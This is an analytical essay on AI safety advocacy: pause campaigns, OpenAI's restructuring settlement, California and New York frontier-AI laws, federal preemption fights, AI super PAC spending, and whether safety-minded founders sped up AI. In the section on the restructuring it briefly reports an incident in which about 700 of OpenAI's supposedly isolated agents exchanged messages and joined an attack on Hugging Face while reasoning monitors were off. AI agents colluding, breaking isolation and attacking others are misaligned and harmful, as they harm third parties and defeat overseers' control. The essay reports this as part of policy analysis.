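Politicians have changed more than the public has. More than 110 British lawmakers signed ControlAI's statement before the incidents of July 2026. In March of that year, Sanders proposed halting construction of new data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) opened with warnings of catastrophe from experts and industry leaders. After the July incidents, he called for a ban on superintelligence itself. The warnings probably gave him his reasons, and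 the incidents made a much bolder demand seem sensible.

Campaigners disagree about whether to ally with people who dislike AI for other reasons. ControlAI says it does not support moratoriums on data centres, because they don't deal with the risk of extinction. This keeps its message honest and its appeal bipartisan, but it means not joining some of the most popular opposition to AI.

### Whether a pause is worth more later

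Some people who take extinction seriously think the campaigners are asking for the right thing too early. The researcher Carl Shulman supported the extinction statement of 2023 but not the pause letter. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that a pause helps most when AI is powerful and improving very fast, because having two years for safety work instead of two months could then decide the outcome. Evidence of danger would also be clearer by then, so political support would be easier to find.

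An early pause could even make a later one harder. If only the most worried companies stopped, the least worried would gain on them. The same would happen between countries, especially under a pause like the one in the letter, which covered training large models but not building chip factories. The more careful companies and countries would then have less of a lead to use for safety work when it mattered most. Shulman also pointed out that political support is limited, and thought campaigners should use it for measures that improve safety more and annoy fewer people, such as government supervision of the companies.

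Elmore replied in 2025, in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, that people were misusing Shulman's argument. She said he had told her that he meant unilateral pauses, which PauseAI doesn't ask for. The interview supports her, since he said he might think differently about a binding agreement among all the great powers. His objection therefore applies much more to the 2023 letter, which began by asking companies to stop voluntarily, than to a treaty.

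She had also argued that nobody knows how long it takes to win support for a pause, so campaigners can't wait until the best moment and then start. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, likewise urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. Not waiting seems right for campaigning, even if Shulman is right about when the pause itself should begin. A country that wants the option of a treaty in a crisis needs politicians who already understand the reason for one.

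He wanted to save the pause for when AI begins to speed up its own improvement. By November 2026 METR thought this was happening at Anthropic, so his argument now supports a pause.

### Violence and unwanted publicity

When a large audience hears that a few companies may kill everyone, someone in it may decide to attack them. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the man linked to one attack had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, under a name taken from a fictional holy war against thinking machines. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence and intimidation. The article suggests such an attack may have been foreseeable, given how a small technical community had raised the alarm.

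Anyone can join a public chat server, so the messages don't show that PauseAI encouraged him. There is still a risk of violence, and it grows with the audience. Campaigners can reduce it by rejecting violence before anything happens and by giving frightened people something lawful to do, such as writing to a representative or joining a march. Staying silent would not remove the risk, because the heads of the AI companies have also said publicly that AI might cause human extinction.

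A warning can also attract people to the technology. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. DeepMind's founders did meet one of their first investors through Yudkowsky's institute, though Altman may also have enjoyed teasing a critic. Campaigners risk the same effect on governments when they describe superintelligence as overwhelmingly powerful. In September 2026, days before he received China's president, Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

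This was a good reason for caution in 2010, when few investors had thought about AGI, but it is much weaker now that the companies advertise the power of their own models. The early warnings also reached mostly technologists and investors, who could respond by building AI, whereas voters and backbench politicians can at most ask for a law.

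## Where quiet and open pressure met in the same fight

Quiet work in Washington in 2022 is hard to compare with open campaigning in London in 2026 because the politics of AI changed so much in between. A few decisions allow a fairer comparison, since people tried to influence them both publicly and privately during the same months. These decisions also test a popular compromise view that neither approach gets far without the other, because campaigners make politicians want to act and insiders give them a usable text, as RAND did for Biden's executive order.

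### OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to free its business from the control of its non-profit. Because the non-profit was a charity, OpenAI needed to avoid objections from Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where it operates, and Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where it is registered. Delaware's attorney general is responsible for making sure charities there keep to their purpose.

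OpenAI negotiated in private with the offices of both attorneys general. In April 2025 twelve of its former employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit, arguing that the non-profit's control was essential to the mission. Later that month a coalition called Not For Private Gain published an open letter, signed by former employees, law professors and Nobel laureates, asking the attorneys general to stop the plan. On 5 May OpenAI said that the non-profit would stay in control after all, and credited its discussions with civic leaders and the two offices. The private talks continued for almost six more months, until the attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead on 28 October in return for 20 concessions.

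In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview, the coalition's lawyer Tyler Whitmer compares the result with both the old structure and the first plan.

| | Old structure | Plan of December 2024 | Settlement of October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-profit's power | Full control of the company | A minority shareholder's vote | Appoints the company's directors; its safety committee can halt releases |
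| If mission and profit conflict | Mission comes first | No priority for the mission | Mission comes first on safety and security only |
| Non-profit's stake | Returns above the investors' cap | About 10–20% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more if the company grows tenfold |
| Attorneys general | Broad authority through the charity | Far less authority | Regular meetings, and 21 days' notice of major changes |

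Whitmer calls the settlement much better than the December plan but "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been". The public lost its exclusive claim on AGI, which the company can now sell like any other product.

Whitmer thinks public advocacy gave the attorneys general the confidence to challenge a rich opponent. But he is crediting his own side, and both offices had begun questioning OpenAI in 2024, before the coalition existed. Musk's lawsuit was also pressuring the company. The timing does support Whitmer's claim, since OpenAI gave way on control within two weeks of the letter. The attorneys general had the power to force concessions, and the campaign probably made it harder for them to settle for less, but nobody has shown that it produced any particular concession.

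In September 2026 the coalition checked whether OpenAI was keeping its side of the deal. Not For Private Gain (2026) judged it compliant with five of the 20 concessions and presumed compliance with eight more. The coalition rated three as "potentially noncompliant", one as partly met and one as uncertain. The other two were not yet due. So even lawyers who knew the agreement well could confirm from public information that OpenAI was meeting only a quarter of the concessions.

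The safety committee has used its power over releases. Zico Kolter, its chairman, testified in the Musk trial that it had formally asked for delays twice and had caused others by requesting more data. He said the company had not pushed back. OpenAI has not published which models he meant or what worried the committee.

The coalition's strongest doubts concern the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them joined the attack. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The tools that monitor the models' reasoning were not running on that test. The coalition could not find out whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. The committee's members are part-time directors,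 and there is no public evidence that they have their own staff.

Under one of the concessions, OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have a second director who, like Kolter, sat only on the non-profit's board. The coalition reported that OpenAI had not yet named one. Paul Christiano's appointment that September appears to meet the requirement, because he has a vote only on the non-profit's board. If so, public campaigning against OpenAI helped create the seat from which he hopes to change the company from inside.

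### California's two bills

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. The bill covered models whose training cost over $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. The state could have sued a company for taking unreasonable risks even if no one had yet been hurt.

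Anthropic wrote to lawmakers in July, offering to support the bill if they amended it. It wanted the state to sue companies mainly after a catastrophe, and to consider the quality of their safety plans when it did. It also asked lawmakers to drop a proposed agency for frontier models. In August they removed the agency and sharply limited the state's power to sue before any harm. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said he was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should make such rules.

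More than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies publicly asked Newsom to sign the bill. Musk also supported it, while Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed it. Both houses passed it comfortably, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

Anthropic's defenders can say that its amendments helped the bill pass the legislature. But the sponsors had given up much of the state's power to act before a disaster, and got only a lukewarm letter from Anthropic in return. The veto is weak evidence for one drafter's conclusion that the bill was too bold, because the bill had already been softened.

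After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise him. In June 2025 they recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, along these lines. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which turns the companies' scaling policies into a legal duty. They must also report critical incidents within 15 days. Lawmakers left out two parts of SB 1047, the requirement to be able to shut a model down and the liability for catastrophes. Shortly before the final vote, they also removed a requirement for outside audits. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

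Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked him to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Lawmakers allowed something similar only for incident reports.

This case best supports the view that open and quiet work depend on each other. Because of the public fight over SB 1047, Newsom needed to answer the people he had disappointed, and the academics helped him do so with a law he could sign, though it was much weaker than SB 1047.

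Not For Private Gain describes how a law that makes companies keep their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new framework to comply with SB 53 and the European code. It is narrower than OpenAI's existing Preparedness Framework. The older document requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches certain critical capabilities, and it covers models OpenAI uses internally. The new one mostly covers released models, and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside advice. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the new framework but not the old one.

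Campaigning openly also brought legal pressure. In August 2025 OpenAI served a subpoena on Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, which had sponsored both California bills and opposed the restructuring. OpenAI sought evidence in Musk's lawsuit and said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics, which Encode denied. But it also demanded Calvin's private messages about SB 53. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that this did not look good. Calvin later helped write the coalition's review of the 20 concessions.

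### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, written by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, by large majorities. Their version barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Anthropic's Jack Clark complained that the state might impose huge fines for minor technical violations, which could hurt smaller companies.

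Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes with the legislature before signing the bill in December. The final law is close to SB 53. It drops the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, which is shorter than California's, and created an office to oversee the law. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result and asked for a federal law.

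The legislature publicly passed a strong bill, which the governor then weakened in private. Her changes moved the bill in the direction the industry wanted, but outsiders can't tell how much of this was due to the companies and how much to her own wish to match California's rules.

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls the Illinois law of July 2026 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California's lawmakers had given up audits ten months earlier. A weak law can therefore be a first step toward a stronger one, as people who accept compromises often hope, although here the stronger law came from a different state.

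The state bills also show that the same people can campaign and help write laws. Encode's lawyers campaigned in public and worked on the text of both California bills. Whitmer's coalition gave the attorneys general detailed legal arguments and published them, and ControlAI helped draft an amendment in Britain. Lawmakers need people who can write a workable bill, but those people don't have to work quietly or be on good terms with AI companies. Company insiders contributed technical knowledge, since the idea of a safety framework came from them and from METR, but in these negotiations the insiders mostly asked for less regulation.

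### The vote of 99 to 1

While states were writing AI laws, the industry was asking Congress to block them. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to override state rules on AI. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the attacks on Biden's executive order, drafted a Senate version that tied the ban to federal money for broadband.

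Opponents organised mostly in public. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress, and 17 Republican governors followed. Child-safety groups, musicians worried about imitations of their voices, and conservative populists such as Steve Bannon also objected. In June Amodei wrote in *The New York Times* that a ten-year ban was too blunt and proposed a federal transparency standard for companies.

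At the end of June, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee privately agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and artists. Critics thought the exceptions were too weak, and Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from the bill.

The margin exaggerates how united the senators were. Once Blackburn had withdrawn, the provision was going to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Still, a private bargain collapsed under public pressure faster here than in any of the other cases. The opponents only wanted to stop a bad AI law, so they did not have to agree on what a good one would contain, and quiet drafting matters much less in that kind of fight.

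AI safety groups were a small part of the coalition. Most members were defending laws about children, consumers or artists, and few mentioned superintelligence. The state safety laws survived largely because of people with other concerns. ControlAI stays out of the campaign against data centres, but this vote shows how useful such allies can be.

### Attempts to block state laws since 2025

Republican leaders in the House tried again that autumn but failed to attach a ban to the annual defence bill. Trump then acted alone, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. On 11 December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws, and he threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed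 a statement that federal rules already override some state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the president and the commission had no such power.

None of this was law, but it could still pressure a state. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a weaker one.

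Congress was still working on its own version. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would have blocked state laws about AI development for three years and required audits of the largest companies twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that unions and consumer groups also objected. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

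In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would impose stricter duties on larger companies, including independent audits and incident reports. In exchange, states could not impose new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The bill would give safety advocates nationwide rules similar to the ones they had won in those states, but remove the chance to win stronger ones state by state.

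### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides also tried to get sympathetic lawmakers elected. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political groups that can spend without limit but may not coordinate with candidates), wanted light regulation and a single national standard to replace state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists its main donors as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who together gave $25 million. A rival network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards and got $20 million from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats.

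Anthropic's donation deserves the same scrutiny as Brockman's. The company was helping to elect the people who would regulate it, and the money went to a type of non-profit that usually doesn't have to name its donors, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Leading the Future was no more open. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the super PAC sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog group said this broke disclosure rules.

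The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York City. They spent $50.7 million on primaries, $21.3 million of it on him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry defeated the author of the RAISE Act without electing an opponent of it. Bores said afterwards that the spending had drawn attention to AI. Leading the Future may still have frightened some lawmakers away from the subject, but the governor of Illinois signed the audit law in July.

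The table shows closely watched races in which at least one network spent money. The figures come from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Some of the money went to the candidate's primary campaign.

| Race | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York 12 (primary) | $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
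| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Graham | None listed | Graham lost |
| Florida 25 | $260,000 for Moskowitz | $857,000 for Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1 | $590,000 for Flint | None listed | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1 | $509,000 for Buckhout | None listed | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama 2 | None listed | $960,000 for Marques | Marques lost |
| Colorado 8 | None listed | $600,000 against Evans | Evans lost |
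| Nebraska Senate | None listed | $274,000 for Ricketts | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future and Public First each got the result it wanted in only two of its five races. In South Carolina, the industry's money itself became an issue because the Democrat, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

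Both networks can point to better records. An article republished by Rep. Lieu's office said that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed by the summer had won their primaries, and that every candidate Public First supported had won except Bores. But as *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) explains, such figures mean little because super PACs spread small sums among candidates who are almost certain to win, which raises their win rates and earns them some goodwill.

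The results are also weak evidence of what voters think of AI safety. Democrats won control of Congress in a bad year for Republicans, and most of the Republicans whom Public First or the industry network supported in close races lost despite the money. Voters were clearer about data centres, which they opposed in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

The election changed who will write the federal law. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November Trahan, whose own bill would have stopped states from adding new duties, called for a federal "floor" instead. States could keep stronger protections, and the federal law would override only weaker ones. Years of public opposition to blocking state laws, and a Democratic House from January, made this position easier to take.

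A federal floor that lets states pass "more protective" laws needs to define that phrase. A state might require faster incident reports but fewer audits, for example, and somebody would have to decide whether its law survives. If Congress leaves that decision to the courts, companies could challenge the state laws one at a time, and the public campaigns that defeated the ten-year ban in July 2025 would be of little help. Good drafting will matter more than it did then.

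## Would AI have advanced as fast without them?

Nearly every plan that worked through an AI company helped make AI more capable, by bringing in money, talent or ideas. The usual defence is that somebody else would have done the same. If so, the plans did little harm, and even a modest gain in safety would justify them. If not, people who feared AI sped up its development by years in exchange for some safety research.

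### The charge

*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, by the analyst Ben Landau-Taylor (2025), argues that nobody has accelerated AI more than the people who warn about it. He says they gave the industry its founders, early money and recruits, and the belief that superintelligence was possible. Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel both donated to Yudkowsky's circle and invested early in DeepMind. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference in 2015 and helped found OpenAI months later. From 2015 to 2022, effective altruists invited the heads of AI companies to speak and recruit at their conferences. Landau-Taylor compares the people who warn about AI to environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power resulted in coal plants.

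He also thinks people could have predicted this. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement, one of them then the head of MIRI, whether their campaign might inspire people to build AI faster. By his account, both knew the argument and agreed that this could happen, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh that risk.

The journalist Karen Hao likewise says that zeal about AGI drives much of the acceleration. In a 2025 interview with The Diplomat, *Why AI Companies Are Modern Day Empires*, she describes "boomers", who expect AGI to bring utopia, and "doomers", who expect it to bring ruin. Each camp concludes that its own people must control AGI. She also thinks a few people's choices mattered enormously. In Green European Journal's *Toppling the AI Empire*, she credits OpenAI with the decisions to scale at all costs, to work with large language models and to give them a chat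 window.

This shows that worried people contributed a great deal, but a list of contributions can't show what would have happened without them.

### Tallinn's defence

Tallinn made his fortune from Skype and was an early investor in Anthropic as well as DeepMind. He wrote that Anthropic's founders could easily have found the money elsewhere. He says prominent AI founders generally "have no trouble raising funds", and points to other companies that former OpenAI staff started with venture capital. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. His shares are also a hedge, because they rise in value if AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks the world will most need his donations. He has tried to imagine a world in which he didn't invest, and it doesn't seem obviously better to him.

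This argument is convincing for Anthropic in 2021, since its founders had just built GPT-3. It is much less convincing for DeepMind, whose founders were not yet prominent when they first looked for money to build something few investors took seriously.

A bolder defence is that AI would have arrived later but more dangerously. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a world without DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Cloud companies sell language models as dull office software, and most people first notice them in 2025. Nobody talks about general intelligence, so nobody spends much on larger models until the companies discover that making them larger is worthwhile. By 2027 they are spending billions of dollars on training with much better chips. Progress is then faster than it was in reality, and almost nobody is working on safety.

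The essay includes the caveat that "none of this is evidence". Its imagined world also removes too much, because in it the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never worry about AI and nobody outside science fiction takes AGI seriously. A fairer test of the indirect plans would keep the warnings and the independent research, and remove only the companies that worried people founded, funded or joined.

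### Whether language models would have come

AI would almost certainly have advanced as fast anyway. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind all these models, in 2017. In January 2020, four months before OpenAI published GPT-3, Google announced a chatbot called Meena, and it announced a stronger one, LaMDA, in 2021. It released neither to the general public. Two of the engineers responsible left Google and founded Character.AI because they wanted to get a product to users, rather than to prevent a catastrophe. The company opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out.

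Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) compared AI companies by their publications, citations, training runs and new algorithms. Google, OpenAI and Meta led, and had developed a large share of the innovations behind language models. Google and Meta had both built large AI research groups for commercial reasons. Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's group, never accepted the safety movement's arguments.

Falling hardware prices support the same conclusion. Training a model like GPT-3 took roughly $1–10 million of computing. If a run cost $5 million in 2020 and the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the same run would cost $1.25 million in 2025 and about $310,000 in 2030, which a university could afford. As early as 2022, a large international group of academics trained a comparable model, BLOOM, on a supercomputer with €3 million of computing from French research agencies, though by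 then they had GPT-3 to imitate.

In her book *Empire of AI*, Hao calls everything OpenAI did "the opposite of inevitable". Ngo quotes the passage in *What just happened?* and rejects her claim that only OpenAI could have produced these models, arguing that she doesn't take the fall in hardware prices seriously enough. He seems right about that, but cheap computing only guarantees that somebody would have trained such a model eventually.

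### How much later

Google's behaviour supports both sides. It had the researchers, the chips and a working chatbot, but it still held back. Remmelt Ellen, the critic of Anthropic, says that even after GPT-3, Google's head of AI research could not persuade its executives to invest much more in language models. After ChatGPT came out, Google's management declared a "code red", and the company announced a public chatbot within ten weeks. The technology must have been nearly ready for Google to move so quickly, but the company lacked a reason to release it until a rival released ChatGPT.

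Dario Amodei's plan for a huge leap in scale met resistance inside OpenAI too. According to an account that the blogger henryaj quotes in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, many of Amodei's colleagues doubted that it would work, and some thought a gradual approach would be more scientific. If OpenAI's own researchers were unsure, other companies had even less reason to try it.

The most careful published estimate comes from Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which found that DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, and that Meta took 23 months to replicate GPT-3 and share the result. These figures show how fast a rich company can follow OpenAI, but not whether it would have built such a model first. Gopher also wasn't independent of OpenAI, because Geoffrey Irving, who worked on it, had come to DeepMind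 from there.

Ben Cottier, who did the study, therefore tried to work out how surprising GPT-3 had been. One of his three methods was to extend the trends in computing power from before GPT-3's publication and see when they would have reached a training run of its size. Depending on the trend, this was 9 to 75 months after the real date. From all three methods, he concluded that GPT-3 had come about 11 months early. He then consulted people who had worked on large models. Irving said that GPT-3 had given DeepMind "an organizational push", while a former Google engineer had found it impressive but not surprising. Cottier finally estimated that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on scaling by six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months.

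Other people have offered rougher figures, often in passing on LessWrong.

| Missing from the imagined world | Estimated delay | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models | A few days for powerful AI | His own "wild" guess |
| GPT-3 | 6 months for scaling at DeepMind and Google | Computing trends and interviews |
| Anthropic, over nine months in 2022–23 | 3–5 months for AI progress | A critic's guess, from features that rivals had to match |
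| OpenAI | "At least a few years" for something like ChatGPT | Ellen's guess |
| OpenAI | 3–7 years for something like ChatGPT | Another critic's guess |
| The whole rationalist movement | About 5 years, or 10–40 | Two impressions of what other people believed |

The figures differ so much partly because they answer different questions. One man's research can have little effect even if his company has a large one, and delaying the first popular chatbot would not necessarily delay powerful AI by the same amount. Only Cottier's figure comes with a method readers can check. A reader of Ngo's history asked for a proper accounting of the harm with "numbers instead of just vibes", but nobody has produced one.

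For something like ChatGPT, a delay of one to four years seems most likely. Google hesitated for a long time, so a delay of less than a year seems unlikely. But Character.AI's founders had been impatient to release a chatbot since before GPT-3, so the delay probably wouldn't have been much longer than four years.

It is unclear how much those years mattered. The critic who guessed 3–7 years compares two simplified worlds. In one, the price of computing alone decides when AGI arrives, so releasing ChatGPT early only gives people more warning. In the other, AGI needs a series of discoveries, and making one early brings the rest forward. The critic thinks reality is closer to the second. A reader replied that most alignment research from before language models would have been a dead end anyway, because researchers had the wrong idea of what AI would be like. On that view, the time that matters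 is between the first good language models and AGI, and OpenAI may not have shortened it.

### How many competitors

The movement's influence is easiest to see in the number of competitors. OpenAI was a response to DeepMind, and both Anthropic and Musk's xAI came out of quarrels at OpenAI. Without these companies, the race would probably have begun among Google, Meta, Microsoft and some Chinese developers. Those companies are formidable, but most had profitable businesses to protect, and Google at least was in no hurry.

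More competitors make restraint harder. If each pair of companies must trust each other to slow down, two companies need one agreement, three need three, and five need ten. A company with an even chance of winning also gains more from making AI safe than one with a one-in-three chance, because it is more likely to have to live with the result. However, one LessWrong writer who had disapproved of founding both OpenAI and Anthropic now thinks founding Anthropic was a good choice, but still thinks founding OpenAI was a bad one. That position is coherent because a race was already under way by 2021, so a more careful entrant could do some good without having started it.

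Other companies did catch up. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* cites an index of AI capabilities on which Meta's best model was one point behind Anthropic's in July 2024, and xAI's matched one of OpenAI's strongest a year later. The Chinese company DeepSeek had its breakthrough in between. So by the mid-2020s the race would have continued if any one of the three leaders had dropped out, which supports the case of people who joined late. But this is little evidence about 2019. Cottier and colleagues found that Tencent and Baidu had less impact than the American leaders on many of their measures. Huawei helped train a Chinese model larger than GPT-3 in 2021, but only after GPT-3 had appeared, and with too little computing power to get the most from it.

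### Three groups that each expect the others

Critics also accuse the defenders of inconsistency. A commenter on Ngo's post called it "a kind of accounting fraud" to take credit for the good effects of one's work but treat the bad effects as inevitable. For example, an employee might say that rivals would have built the same model anyway, but that nobody else would have made it safe.

Both halves of that claim can be true if the rivals really are less careful, but people usually assume this without giving evidence about the rivals. Critics can make the same mistake in reverse. Ellen blames OpenAI for scaling up language models, arguing that no other company was ready to do it as OpenAI did, but gives it no credit for training its chatbot to behave, arguing that customers and regulators would have insisted on this from any company.

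Even an honest weighing of benefits and harms can give the wrong answer when several groups reason the same way. Suppose three groups fear AI and are each deciding whether to build it. If none does, less worried companies will produce dangerous AI in ten years. The first group to enter brings that date forward by four years, because it shows everyone what is possible. Each further group brings it forward another six months. Every group that enters also does safety work worth one extra year of preparation.

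| Groups that enter | Dangerous AI arrives | Years lost | Value of safety work | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Year 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | Year 6 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Two | Year 5.5 | 4.5 | 2 | −2.5 |
| Three | Year 5 | 5 | 3 | −2 |

Each group expects the other two to enter. Its own entry would then speed AI up by half a year and add a year's worth of safety, so it enters and reports a net gain of half a year. The three reported gains total 1.5 years, but the world is two years worse off. No group has counted the time lost when the first group entered, because each assumed another would go first.

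If there is also a company that doesn't share the three groups' fears and will enter whatever they do, dangerous AI arrives in year 6 even if they stay out. Their entry brings that forward by 1.5 years, to year 4.5, but adds three years' worth of safety, so the world is 1.5 years better off overall. If the groups aren't sure whether such a company exists, entering together makes sense only if they think the chance that it does is above 57%.

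Most of the people who started the AI race feared AI, and the "somebody else" they expected to build it if they didn't was often another person who shared that fear. But Google and the founders of Character.AI seem to have been unworried competitors who would have entered the race anyway, though perhaps later.

### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

Ngo proposes assuming that you are choosing for many more people than yourself. A group in the example would then ask what happens if all three enter, see a loss of two years, and stay out. His reasons are that other people copy what respected colleagues do, that those who share your beliefs will tend to reach the same decision, and that underestimating your influence is a worse mistake than overestimating it. He compares the usual argument for joining a race to the reasoning of an investor who knows the market is a bubble but plans to sell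 just before it bursts, even though too many others have the same plan.

Tallinn accepts part of this. He conceded that people could fairly criticise his investments, and he had in mind functional decision theory, under which people should choose as if they were setting the output of every decision process like their own. Wei Dai, whose refusal to invest in Anthropic had prompted the remark, declined the compliment. He thinks human decisions have so little in common that the theory would cover hardly anyone besides exact copies of oneself.

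Dai's doubt is reasonable, but the rule doesn't depend on an exotic theory. The founders of these companies read the same essays, went to the same conferences and hired from one another. Each could have predicted that the others would find the same argument persuasive, and could have talked to them about it.

A more practical weakness is that the rule works only if most of the people who might enter follow it. Otherwise, those who follow it stay out and an unworried company goes ahead without them. One of Ellen's readers made this objection about jobs. The reader thought that if everyone who worries about AI refused to work on it, the main effect would be to leave the work to people who worry less, and the slowdown would be small by comparison. This argument was weak in 2015, when few people outside the movement were trying to build AGI, but it is much stronger now that thousands are.

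### Records that could narrow the range

Cottier made his range wide partly because he knew almost nothing about what DeepMind and Google had been planning when GPT-3 came out. Those plans probably survive in company files. A Google team's request for computing power from before May 2020 would show how large a model the team meant to train without OpenAI's example. Minutes of the decisions to hold back Meena and LaMDA might show whether Google was a few months from a release or had no plans for one.

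Similar records could test the other claims. Letters from venture capitalists offering to fund Anthropic in 2021 would support Tallinn's claim, and investors' early rejections of DeepMind would show how much his money and Thiel's had mattered. Budgets at Meta, Baidu and Tencent from before and after ChatGPT would show how much of their spending was a reaction to it. The dates on these records matter more than people's later explanations, because once a rival has succeeded, many people will believe they had been about to do the same.

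Companies rarely publish such documents by choice. OpenAI's founding emails came out largely through Musk's lawsuit.
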